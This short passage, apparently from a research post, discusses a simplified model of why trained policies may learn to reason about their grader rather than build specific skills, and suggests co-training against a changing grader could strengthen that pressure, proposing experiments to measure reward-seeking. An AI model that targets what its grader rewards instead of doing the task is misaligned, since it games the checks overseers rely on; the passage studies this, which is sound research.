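The model assumes that reasoning about the grader gives better results on average from the start and transfers at least as well as the specific skills. It also assumes that improving at a specific skill doesn't help a policy that reasons about the grader. The post calls some of the model's assumptions unrealistic and recommends testing them in small experiments.

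Co-training may add a similar pressure, because the grader keeps changing. When the grader learns to reject a trick, a policy that relies on it loses its reward, but one that can work out what the current grader rewards can adapt. This is only an inference from the simplified model. Researchers could test it by training one policy against a fixed grader and another against an adapting one, then measuring reward-seeking in both with Højmark and colleagues' method.
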